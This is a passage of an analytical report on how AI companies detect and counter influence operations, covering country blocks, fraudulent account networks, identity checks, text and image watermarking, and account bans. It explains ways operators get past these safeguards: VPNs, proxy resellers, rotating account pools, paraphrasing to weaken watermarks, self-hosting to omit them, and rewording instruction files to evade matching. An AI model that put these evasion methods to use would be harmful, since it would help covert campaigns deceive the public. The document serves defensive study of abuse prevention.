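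Chinese operators used VPNs to get past a similar block at OpenAI and reach ChatGPT. They included the users who drew comic strips about data centres and a second group that attacked American tariffs. OpenAI could not tell why they had chosen American models over Chinese ones, but the block was not enough to make them use a Chinese model instead.

These cases can't show how many people a country block stops, but it probably deters casual users more than the staff of a state institution, who have a budget and instructions to get the work done.

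### Fraudulent accounts by the thousand

The largest documented networks of fake AI accounts were allegedly used to train rival AI models, not to spread propaganda. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the case to argue for limits on AI chip exports. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

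If the account figures are right, they show roughly how many accounts a determined buyer can get. Phone verification for 24,000 accounts would cost $6,240 at the average American price and about $118,000 at the Japanese price. An AI company could easily afford even the higher amount. Proxies and payment cards would add to the cost.

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges across those accounts, an average of about 670 each. An operator who asked for 50 tweets at a time, as the Kenyan operator did, would get more than 33,000 tweets from 670 exchanges. By that measure, even an account that Anthropic eventually bans can supply a sizeable campaign.

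Anthropic's later accusations show two ways of using such a network. It reported that Alibaba made almost 3 million requests a day at its peak from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. It also reported that Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A rate limit low enough to catch an account sending six requests a day would be too strict for honest users, so a company has to notice that thousands of accounts are doing the same thing.

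When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The stronger checks Anthropic had announced in February 2026 for education, security research and start-up accounts did not prevent the move.

Influence operations have much smaller budgets than Alibaba, but they can buy access from proxy services instead of building such a network themselves. These services, which the Chinese companies often used, open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. A customer of such a service never goes through the phone or identity check, and if the AI company bans an account, the service replaces it. The service's price spreads the cost of accounts and bans over many customers.

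Anthropic found that some influence operators had reached Claude through third-party services that hid their internet addresses. It also found fraudulent resellers that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly passed requests to a different model and stole their customers' login details. An operator who pays such a reseller might get a model that refuses often and writes poorly.

Criminals also steal API keys from legitimate customers. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, intruders used a victim's key for about three weeks. Verification at sign-up doesn't prevent this, because the real customer has already passed it, and the victim pays the bill. A spending cap can limit the damage.

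### What the checks cost honest users

Identity checks burden honest users the most, because an honest user usually has only one account and opens it under their own name, while an operator may treat an account as disposable.

TechRadar reported that when Anthropic introduced its identity check in 2026, some users worried about where their documents would end up. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them to its own systems or use them to train models. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also covers facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a person's face and, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak. Illinois and some other jurisdictions treat these templates as biometric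 data.

People also tell AI models things they would not want linked to their legal identity. A dissident who asks for help with a leaflet could be in danger if a government obtained a record connecting the account to their name. Anthropic discloses verification data when the law requires it.

The checks also make mistakes. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user got locked out after the software apparently misread the language of a document, and someone replied that there was no way to try again. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another user complained that the company had refused access without giving a reason, even after the ID check succeeded. Two complaints are not enough to estimate how often this happens. OpenAI now allows retries or appeals in some cases, but its staff still can't override a result. Anthropic lets users make several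 attempts and then contact the company.

Country blocks affect far more people. A student in Tehran who wants help with an essay can't legally open a Claude account, and would need a VPN and a foreign phone number, just like the propaganda office in Mashhad. The two might look alike to Anthropic at sign-up. If both then fail an identity check, the student loses a study aid, while the propaganda office can buy another number or ask a colleague abroad for help.

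Country blocks can also exclude the people an operation targets. In May 2026, Google did not list the Democratic Republic of Congo or the Central African Republic among the countries where paid Gemini plans were available. An agency in France could therefore have subscribed to write more of LKM's articles, while a newsroom in Kinshasa could not have subscribed for help checking them.

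## Watermarks and provenance metadata

Refusals, rate limits and identity checks work while the operator is using the model. A watermark or provenance record stays with the text or image afterwards, so someone who comes across it later can find out that AI made it. People are bad at recognizing AI-generated content unaided. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time.

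Watermarks and provenance metadata don't prevent an operator from posting, and they make distribution harder only if someone checks for them and then labels the post, removes it or investigates the account.

### How a text watermark works

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method that Dathathri, See and colleagues introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do. SynthID-Text makes such choices depend on a secret key:

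1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens (four in the paper's experiments) to produce a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It draws candidates for the next token using the model's own probabilities. In a simple version with three rounds there are eight candidates, and a likely word may fill several of the eight places.
3. The seed gives each candidate a value of 0 or 1 for each round.
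4. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher value wins, chance settles ties, and the winners go on to the next round until one token remains. That token goes into the text.
5. To check a text later, a detector uses the key to recalculate the values of the tokens that appear in it, and averages them.

The detector's basic formula is

score = sum of all the values ÷ (number of tokens × number of rounds)

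The values in text written without the key should average about 0.5, because each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Marked text has a higher average because the sampling favored tokens with high values. The detector doesn't need the model, so checking takes little compute.

The watermark doesn't make the text noticeably worse. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%, well within chance. Text quality would therefore give an operator no reason to avoid a marked model.

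### Why a short post carries too little signal

The watermark can work only where the model has a real choice of words. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could be swapped for similar ones. Seven of the eight match the key with the watermark, compared with four by chance without it. These numbers are illustrative, but they are enough to work out the effect of text length.

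If a text has n swappable words and k of them match the key, the strength of the evidence is roughly

z = (k − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

Here n/2 is the number of matches expected by chance, and √n/2 is the typical deviation from that number in unmarked text. In long unmarked texts, z exceeds 2.3 about 1% of the time, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags a text only when z is at least 2.3. The table applies Every's proportions to other lengths.

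| Length | Swappable words | Matches in marked text | z | Chance of as many matches in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 4 | 4 (the maximum) | 2.0 | 1 in 16 |
| 55 words | 8 | 7 | 2.1 | 1 in 28 |
| 150 words | 22 | 19 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 750 words | 109 | 95 | 7.8 | Less than 1 in a trillion |

The 30-word post is too short for the detector to identify as watermarked, even when every swappable word matches the watermark. A 750-word article, the length assumed earlier for LKM's fake news sites, is long enough for the detector to conclude that it is almost certainly watermarked.

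Real detectors use more words than this, but their results follow the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's tests of its own method, textGrain. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% at 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). The French company Mistral published another method in December 2026, and its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at 256 tokens with 0.1% false alarms. Detection gets much worse below about 60 tokens, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026).

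A factual news story also carries a weaker watermark than an opinion piece of the same length, because names, dates and quotations leave little choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger models, which leaves less room for a watermark.

An investigator who already suspected that a set of accounts belonged together could pool their short posts and test them for a watermark as one text, provided the posts weren't near-copies of each other. The Kenyan operator who requested tweets in batches of 50, for example, would have received about 1,500 words at a time if each tweet ran to 30 words. But the watermark couldn't pick out suspicious accounts in the first place, because a platform that scanned a million human-written posts with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

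### Which companies mark text, and who can check it

Until recently, Google was unusual in watermarking text. It announced SynthID's text version in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (Google DeepMind, 2024) and was using it in the Gemini chatbot by that October. The other large developers followed in 2026, mainly because of a European law.

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that watermark text, including Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, in the app, the API and other companies' cloud services, though it may be less reliable on six older models with some developer settings.

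OpenAI marks much less text. According to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* and Rijo's account of it, the company began adding watermarks for eligible ChatGPT users in the European Union in October 2026. API customers get a watermark only if they turn it on, which someone running a covert campaign is unlikely to do. An agency in France that used ChatGPT might therefore produce watermarked text, while a Russian operator outside the EU, or anyone running an automated program through the API, might not.

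Most readers can't check text from Anthropic or OpenAI for watermarks (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Anthropic offers its text detector to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers that have to check their own output. It doesn't list social media platforms among its examples. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. An open detector would also let operators check their own posts before publishing them.

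Each company's detector recognises only its own watermark. An investigator with a suspicious article may have to ask several companies, and negative answers from all of them would not rule out that AI wrote it.

A positive result also doesn't show that a text is deceptive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own writing could end up with watermarked documents. Anthropic's explanation suggests that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries it because Claude chose every word. A charity's appeal translated by Claude would therefore test positive, as would a fake newsroom's article written by Claude.

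The watermark identifies only the company whose model helped write the text, not the user. The company's investigators could still use it to decide which text to look for in their records, and to help confirm that an article they found online came from their model.

### Marks on images, audio and video

Image generators can mark their output in two ways. An invisible watermark changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Provenance metadata is a separate record inside the file. Many companies use a metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group.

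A C2PA record describes where a file came from and how it was made or edited. The company that makes the record signs it cryptographically, so software can verify who signed it and whether anyone has tampered with it since. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it's much easier to lose. Resizing, converting or screenshotting an image, or uploading it to a website, can break or remove the record.

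OpenAI has added C2PA records to its images since 2024. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it announced that it would also use Google's SynthID watermark, which is more likely than C2PA records to survive a screenshot. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July 2026. Claude attaches C2PA records to the image files it produces.

Unlike the text detectors, several image detectors are public. A review of summer 2026's new tools by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, says that anyone can ask Gemini whether an image or video came from Google's AI, and that OpenAI, Meta and TikTok have websites for checking files. OpenAI's site can't yet check video. These tools mostly recognise only their own company's output, and OpenAI warns developers that "not detected" doesn't rule out that another company's model made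 the content.

### What survives editing and sharing

The few published measurements cover different marks and different changes, so they don't show which company's watermark is best.

| Mark | What happened to the content | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's textGrain | Nothing, 400-token passages | About 95% |
| OpenAI's textGrain | A quarter of the words changed | 17% |
| Meta's Content Seal for images | Nothing | 100% |
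| Meta's Content Seal for images | Cropping | 45% |

The Meta figures come from a Reuters test of 40 images. The sample size is from AI or Not, which sells a competing detector. OECD's *Meta's AI Image Detector Fails to Identify Cropped AI-Generated Images* (2026) confirms that the tool missed 55% of the cropped images. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. People often crop pictures before sharing them, so honest users may remove the mark accidentally.

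SynthID seems sturdier. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, described it as fairly resistant to cropping and resizing. But the EBU saw it fail to flag a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

Whether a text watermark survives depends on how an operation works. LKM's articles, which software could publish automatically, would probably have kept a watermark intact. An operation whose staff rewrite every draft would weaken the watermark but lose much of the time that AI had saved. Paraphrasing with another model weakens the watermark with less effort.

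SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, and if a hosted model translates a propagandist's article, the translation carries that model's watermark. But if someone later translates a marked article with a different tool, a detector using the original key probably won't find the watermark.

Another risk is "spoofing," in which someone imitates the watermark on text the model never wrote. Dathathri and colleagues list it among the open problems. An influence operation could use it to discredit a genuine document as AI-generated.

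### From the mark to a label

A mark on an image reaches a reader only if the generator adds it, it survives the upload, and the platform looks for it, recognises it and displays a label. Indicator tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%.

A second audit in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

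The failures often occurred when one company's platform had to recognise another company's AI images. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI correctly. But Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI had marked its images with an IPTC metadata field, which those platforms apparently weren't reading or acting on. This is more a coordination problem than a technical one, and it should be easier to fix than a watermark that disappears when someone crops a picture. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (Gutelle, 2026), which may help.

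An influence operation would probably get even fewer labels than the auditors did, because it can pick a generator that adds no mark. The March audit used tools from three companies that have promised to mark their output. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no marking at some of the AI developers it reviewed.

Labelling only some AI images might help influence operators, because people who get used to seeing labels may take an unlabelled fake for a real photograph.

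### Marks in real operations

Public evidence that a watermark has exposed an influence operation is hard to find. For text, this is partly because Claude's watermarks began only with models launched from 2 August 2026, and Anthropic had disrupted all its published cases by the end of that month. LKM's articles therefore can't show whether a text watermark would have led anyone to the network sooner.

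Images offer a better test, because some generators were already marking them in 2024. Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that sends fabricated stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers and spreads them on social media. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, an investigation with the non-profit Reset Tech, counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of falsified content from September 2024 onwards. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that most of the content involved AI and that the researchers blamed free consumer tools for the increase in content.

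The researchers could identify only one of those tools with any confidence. They ran images supposedly showing Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris through SightEngine, a classifier that estimates from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. It gave a 99% likelihood that some of them came from Flux AI, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Classifiers can work on content without a watermark, but they give only an estimate, and new generators may not leave the traces they look for.

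A reliable mark would be particularly useful against Operation Overload, which takes up fact-checkers' time. If checking for the mark took seconds, each fake would waste less of that time. The check would still miss pictures from generators that don't add the mark, and it couldn't expose a real picture with a false caption.

A label would tell readers nothing new about some propaganda. Synthetic Lego-style videos circulated widely during the 2026 Iran war, and viewers didn't need a watermark to see that they weren't real footage. According to LLMBase, a website about AI models, the Iran-linked outlet Explosive News could reportedly produce a two-minute video of this kind within 24 hours. Readers also didn't need a label to see that the comic strips about data centres that Chinese operators had ChatGPT draw weren't real. The deception lay in the fake American accounts that posted them, and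 a "made with AI" label wouldn't reveal that the accounts were fake.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest marking rule. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. The rule took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as Ropes & Gray explain, and that grace period has now ended. Some "high-risk" AI systems got a longer delay, until December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

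Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and material published before the deadline needs no label, FEDIL notes. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply and has about 190 signatories, by Anthropic's count. The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July (summarised in DLA Piper, 2026). The text rule exempts "very short text", Information Age reports. The exemption is sensible because a 30-word post can hold little signal, but much of what fake accounts post is that short.

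The duty to mark a file for machines is separate from the duty to tell readers that the content is AI-generated. According to Cobalt, the duty to tell readers falls on people and organisations that use AI professionally, and it covers deepfakes and text on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg says this duty does not apply to text if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The EBU's description of the law as requiring labels on all AI-generated content is therefore too broad.

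An agency that ran a network like LKM's today would probably break this rule, since invented journalists can't take legal responsibility. But to enforce the rule, the authorities would first have to find the agency, whose business already depends on staying hidden.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text. From January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data and show it to users, which addresses the failure that Indicator's audits found. The act will also bar websites that host models for download from knowingly offering models that don't add the hidden data.

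China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and warn users about suspected AI content. The rules govern services in China, so they do little about Chinese operators who post on X or Substack for Americans.

### Why the rules stop at self-hosted models

A text watermark like SynthID is applied by the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities, not by the model itself. On a hosted service, the company runs that software, so it can watermark every customer's text. An operator who self-hosts a model controls this step, as InfoQ points out, and can leave the watermark out. Mistral could mark all the text its own service generates, but a downloaded copy of Ministral 14B would produce marked text only if its user chose to add the watermark. Dathathri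 and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for SynthID-Text.

The law can require a developer to supply the marking software, and California can put pressure on the websites that distribute models, but neither can make an anonymous operator keep the software switched on. A missing mark wouldn't reveal that someone had removed it, since human writing has no mark either. Investigators would have to rely on classifiers instead, which perform inconsistently on text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. That is a serious drawback when investigators are trying to distinguish a real voter from an operator and both write in imperfect English.

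## Detecting and banning accounts

Besides the wording of a single request, an AI company that hosts a model can see what the same account asked for earlier, where the user connected from and whether other accounts send the same instructions. This lets it find operations whose individual requests gave the model no good reason to refuse. In the cost formula, better detection raises q, the chance that a draft gets the operator caught. Losing the account is part of K, the loss each time that happens.

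### How companies find an operation

The companies publish few details of their detection systems, which is sensible because influence operators could use those details to evade detection. But their case reports show the main methods.

Classifiers cover the most accounts because this software can check far more conversations than people could read. It scores requests by how closely they resemble known abuse. Anthropic says its systems can detect signs of planning a campaign, choosing its targets and writing its material.

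Companies also look for links between accounts, such as a shared phone number or payment card. Two of OpenAI's hacking cases from October 2025 are examples. In one, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In the other, many Korean-language accounts were active in the same narrow time windows. Each stuck to one kind of task, such as converting browser extensions, so on its own it could have passed for the account of a programmer working on a single project.

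Repeated text can link accounts that otherwise seem unrelated. The users in the MEK-linked operation shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but they all worked through an AI agent platform called Viktor. Anthropic found the same playbook in the memory files of every workspace, with banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. These files meant that the users never had to coordinate or even know each other, but investigators could also use them to link the accounts.

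Outside tips can reveal accounts that a company's own systems missed. Investigators then have to work out who runs an account and where its output went. In the LKM case, the news sites' shared infrastructure linked them all to one operator.

Anthropic credits "internal detections" with two of its nine influence cases, the Malaysian platform and the Russian state-media accounts. Five came from its own investigations and two from outside tips. Anthropic doesn't explain how a detection differs from an investigation. Some of the investigations may have started with an automated alert, but people seem to have done much of the work in these cases. Automated systems may catch a larger share of the cruder operations, which Anthropic has less reason to write about.

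### Why a pattern reveals more than a prompt

A hypothetical example shows what a company gains by looking at a whole account. Suppose that 100 out of a million accounts belong to operators, and that a classifier flags 20% of operators' requests and 1% of everyone else's.

| Rule for picking out an account | Operators caught | Honest users caught |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags one particular request | 20 | About 10,000 |
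| It flags at least 10 of the last 100 requests | Almost all 100 | Probably none |

Under the first rule, only about one flagged account in 500 belongs to an operator, so a model that refused every flagged request would mostly refuse honest people. The second rule uses the same mediocre classifier but makes almost no mistakes, because an honest user is very unlikely to set off the classifier ten times.

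The second rule works this well only if honest users set off the classifier at random, and some don't. A campaign worker who writes political posts all day might set it off as often as an operator does. If one honest user in a thousand has a job like that, about 1,000 of them would cross the threshold, ten for every operator. Companies therefore need investigators to look for other evidence, such as invented names, a hidden location or a report to a superior about fake accounts.

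Operators' attempts to hide can add to that evidence. Anthropic's cases include users who told Claude to remove the usual marks of AI writing, and one of the scam networks in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT to remove its long dashes. The AI company can see these instructions even though readers see nothing unusual in the finished post. Many honest users ask for the same thing, so such a request is useful only alongside other signs.

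The operator keeps working while the provider waits for a pattern to emerge. Someone who requests 50 tweets at a time, as the Kenyan operator did, would have 5,000 by the hundredth request.

### One doctrine file, hundreds of sessions

Repetition was particularly easy to recognise in an operation that Anthropic tracks as GTG-84002. A single user ran it through an AI persona called "Deadshot", which used Claude but was hosted on the user's own private platform. The persona's setup contained a master doctrine file, so hundreds of sessions had the same stated mission: "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

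The work had five parts:

- running about 300 fake influencer accounts
- creating a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for a state
- writing testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with no mention of the United Arab Emirates (UAE)
- profiling 18 members of the European Parliament, as well as journalists
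- compiling dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

People also do most of these tasks for honest reasons. Charities write human rights reports, lawyers help witnesses prepare testimony, and lobbyists keep notes on members of parliament. A model given only the request for testimony might reasonably help, but the doctrine file makes it clear that the request is part of a covert campaign.

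The file also listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients, which helped show who the work was for. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

An operator who uses a file like this can't easily do without it, because it keeps hundreds of sessions on the same message and saves the operator from explaining the campaign each time. But another AI model could reword the file for every session with little effort, which would make exact matches useless. The company would then have to search for the same meaning instead of the same words, which is harder and produces more false alarms.

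Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations and doesn't report whether the repeated file helped, so the case doesn't show that repeating one leads to a quick ban. By the time Anthropic found the operation, the user had completed hundreds of sessions, and on 4 June 2026 accounts on X had posted near-identical graphics linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to regional instability.

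Anthropic is also inconsistent about how far the operation got. In its list of trends, it refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of this case, it says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its audience. The case account is safer to rely on because it is more cautious and detailed.

### "Stop News" before and after its ban

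The best case for comparing an operation before and after a ban is a Russian one OpenAI named "Stop News". It used ChatGPT to write articles and comments and create images for social media and for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. OpenAI first reported banning the operation's accounts in October 2024 and reported a second ban a year later, in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). The accounts also produced advertising for Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites, so the operator was probably a marketing firm that sold influence operations alongside ordinary advertising.

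When the operators returned after the first ban, they rarely asked for images, which had been unusually common in the original operation. Instead, they had ChatGPT turn long Russian texts into scripts for short news-style videos and translate the scripts into French. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video model. Other videos had an AI-generated newsreader that doesn't seem to have been made with OpenAI's models. OpenAI couldn't confirm which services the operators used.

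OpenAI quotes VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, which also found that the use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports.

VIGINUM studied this activity as part of a larger investigation. On 12 June 2025, it published a joint report with the EU's diplomatic service and the British Foreign Office about African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). Some of the people who run African Initiative have ties to Russian intelligence services and others once belonged to Wagner, according to Euronews (2025). This is compatible with OpenAI's theory about a marketing firm, since a news agency can hire one.

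#### What the first ban may have caused

The drop in images is the most likely effect of banning the accounts. VIGINUM found far fewer images online. If the operator had simply moved to another company's image generator, only the number of image requests to OpenAI would have fallen. The operator may have decided that distinctive pictures made the operation too easy to recognise.

But Meta had also removed Facebook accounts promoting Russia's role in French-speaking Africa, which it announced in August 2024, according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. Both companies also published what they knew. Nobody can separate the effect of OpenAI's ban from that of Meta's removals or of the publicity.

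The move to video is harder to explain. Losing ChatGPT accounts might have pushed the operator to try other companies' tools, but the operator needed videos for YouTube and TikTok anyway, and used these tools together with ChatGPT. Making the videos took more steps than writing an article and introduced mistakes. One French caption had a grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation, probably because someone who knew little French had transcribed it from the audio.

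If the ban did cause the switch to video, it may have helped the operator reach more people. The 50 videos on the YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views, while the operation's main Africa-focused X account had 172 followers and none of its posts got more than four retweets.

#### What it did not cause

The operation's audience was small after the ban, but there is little sign that it was large before. The YouTube and TikTok channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. The most popular TikTok video got 63,300 views and the least popular got 87. OpenAI found no evidence that other people shared the YouTube videos or that the media cited them.

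OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating on the Breakout Scale from Category Three to Category Two, but this probably corrected an earlier overestimate rather than reflecting an effect of the ban. The original rating had relied on apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge.

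The ban did not end the operation either. VIGINUM found that the sites had apparently been inactive since December 2024, but OpenAI later found the operators writing for websites that posed as the same outlets, and the AI newsreader was praising Russia on TikTok by January 2025. The operators may have replaced the sites that VIGINUM was watching, or they may have taken a break.

The first ban therefore seems to have changed what the operation made without stopping it. The ban's effect on the operation's costs is unknown, because nobody outside the operation knows how many staff hours the new videos took.

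### What a ban takes away

A ban cuts off the operator's access to the model and to anything stored only in the account, but the operator keeps their staff, websites, social media accounts and contacts. An operator who stores instructions elsewhere, as the UAE-linked user did on a private platform, can also load them into another model.

How much a ban hurts an influence operation depends on what the operation was using the model for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that used ChatGPT in very different ways.

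#### "Dark Clark"

The first was a Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark". It was the first that OpenAI had rated Category Five. Its operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. It employed local people, who apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they worked for Russians.

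These employees produced much of the center's published material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Because the reports covered pay, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the operators ran the center rather than just observing it.

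ChatGPT helped with some of the most harmful work, namely fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording from the protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In another fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

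An official denial shows that a claim got the government's attention, which few operations achieve, but not how many people believed it. During a protest, for example, a government might deny a rumour about the water supply before it has spread far.

The ban probably did very little to slow this operation. Someone now has to write the reports to the superior by hand or with another model, and a person can write a fake memo or a short audio script in perhaps an hour. The center's staff could have carried on with their research. OpenAI called the operation its most complex case of a front identity in two and a half years, but it was also one of the least dependent on ChatGPT.

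#### "Bogus Bylines"

The second operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", was Iranian and relied much more on text. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare the pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the invented names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four.

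Losing ChatGPT should hurt this operation more, because an editor is likely to reject a clumsy article or pitch. But any good model can edit English, so the operators only need to open another account, with OpenAI or another provider. Articles already published also stay online unless the outlets remove them.

#### Firms, fronts and lost evidence

OpenAI announced on 25 August 2026 that it had banned the accounts of Russian operators who used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* later observed that this operation's website also stayed online and kept publishing. The site continued to list UNICEF as a partner after UNICEF had denied the partnership. ChatGPT had written the promotional posts but not the site's articles, so the ban could reduce only the promotion.

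Marketing firms have more to lose from a ban because they also need the model for ordinary work. Anthropic says that in the LKM and Kenyan cases it removed the "organization" as well as the account. But it never learned who the Kenyan marketer was, so there it may only have closed the customer record that the account belonged to, which does not stop the same people from registering under another name.

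Bans also deprive the AI company of information. Internal reports revealed how "Dark Clark" worked, and similar work reports in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) revealed how Chinese operators tried to avoid detection. If OpenAI had immediately banned the user whose request for help against Japan's prime minister ChatGPT refused, it might never have learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead anyway. A company that waits may learn about a whole network, but it keeps serving an operator in the meantime.

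### How soon operators return

Replacing a banned account costs very little, so a determined operator has no reason to stay away for long. The companies have reported several operators returning, but most of the dates are too vague to show how long each took to come back.

| Operation | First known action | Next sign of the operator | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News" | OpenAI ban, reported October 2024 | Newsreader videos by January 2025, second ban reported October 2025 | About three months |
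| "A2Z" | OpenAI ban, reported October 2024 | Anthropic report on the same actor's use of Claude, March 2025 | About five months |
| STORM-2035 | Earlier OpenAI action | Listed as repeat activity in June 2025 | Unclear |
| Kenyan marketer | Earlier OpenAI action | Repeat activity at OpenAI, then found on Claude | Unclear |
| "Nine—emdash Line" | OpenAI ban, reported October 2025 | Possibly a Chinese group that attacked US tariffs | Link unproven |

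"A2Z" is the clearest example of an operator who used two companies' models. OpenAI linked the two cases only because Anthropic had published enough detail about its own. OpenAI presents this as a sign that operators move between models. However, the actor may have been using Claude before OpenAI's ban, in which case the ban only cut off access to one of the two companies' models it was already using.

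The link to "Nine—emdash Line" is weaker. An account from the later group shared a cartoon showing Marcos, the Philippine president, taking drugs, and an account from the earlier operation had shared a video on the same theme. OpenAI decided this was not enough to establish a connection. Different operators working for the same government could easily receive the same talking points.

These times are also rough because most are measured from one report to the next, and an operator might come back within days but go unnoticed for months. Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first is the fastest documented, but influence operations rarely have that much money.

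Nobody can calculate from these cases how often banned operators return, because the company that banned them cannot distinguish those who gave up from those who returned undetected.

An operator may be easier to ban the second time. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts, so it built detections for the way that operator works. If the operator's program keeps requesting the same batches, it should be easy to recognise. The operator can change the program, but has to guess which part of it exposed the accounts. This higher risk of being caught again may hinder the operator for longer than losing the account does.

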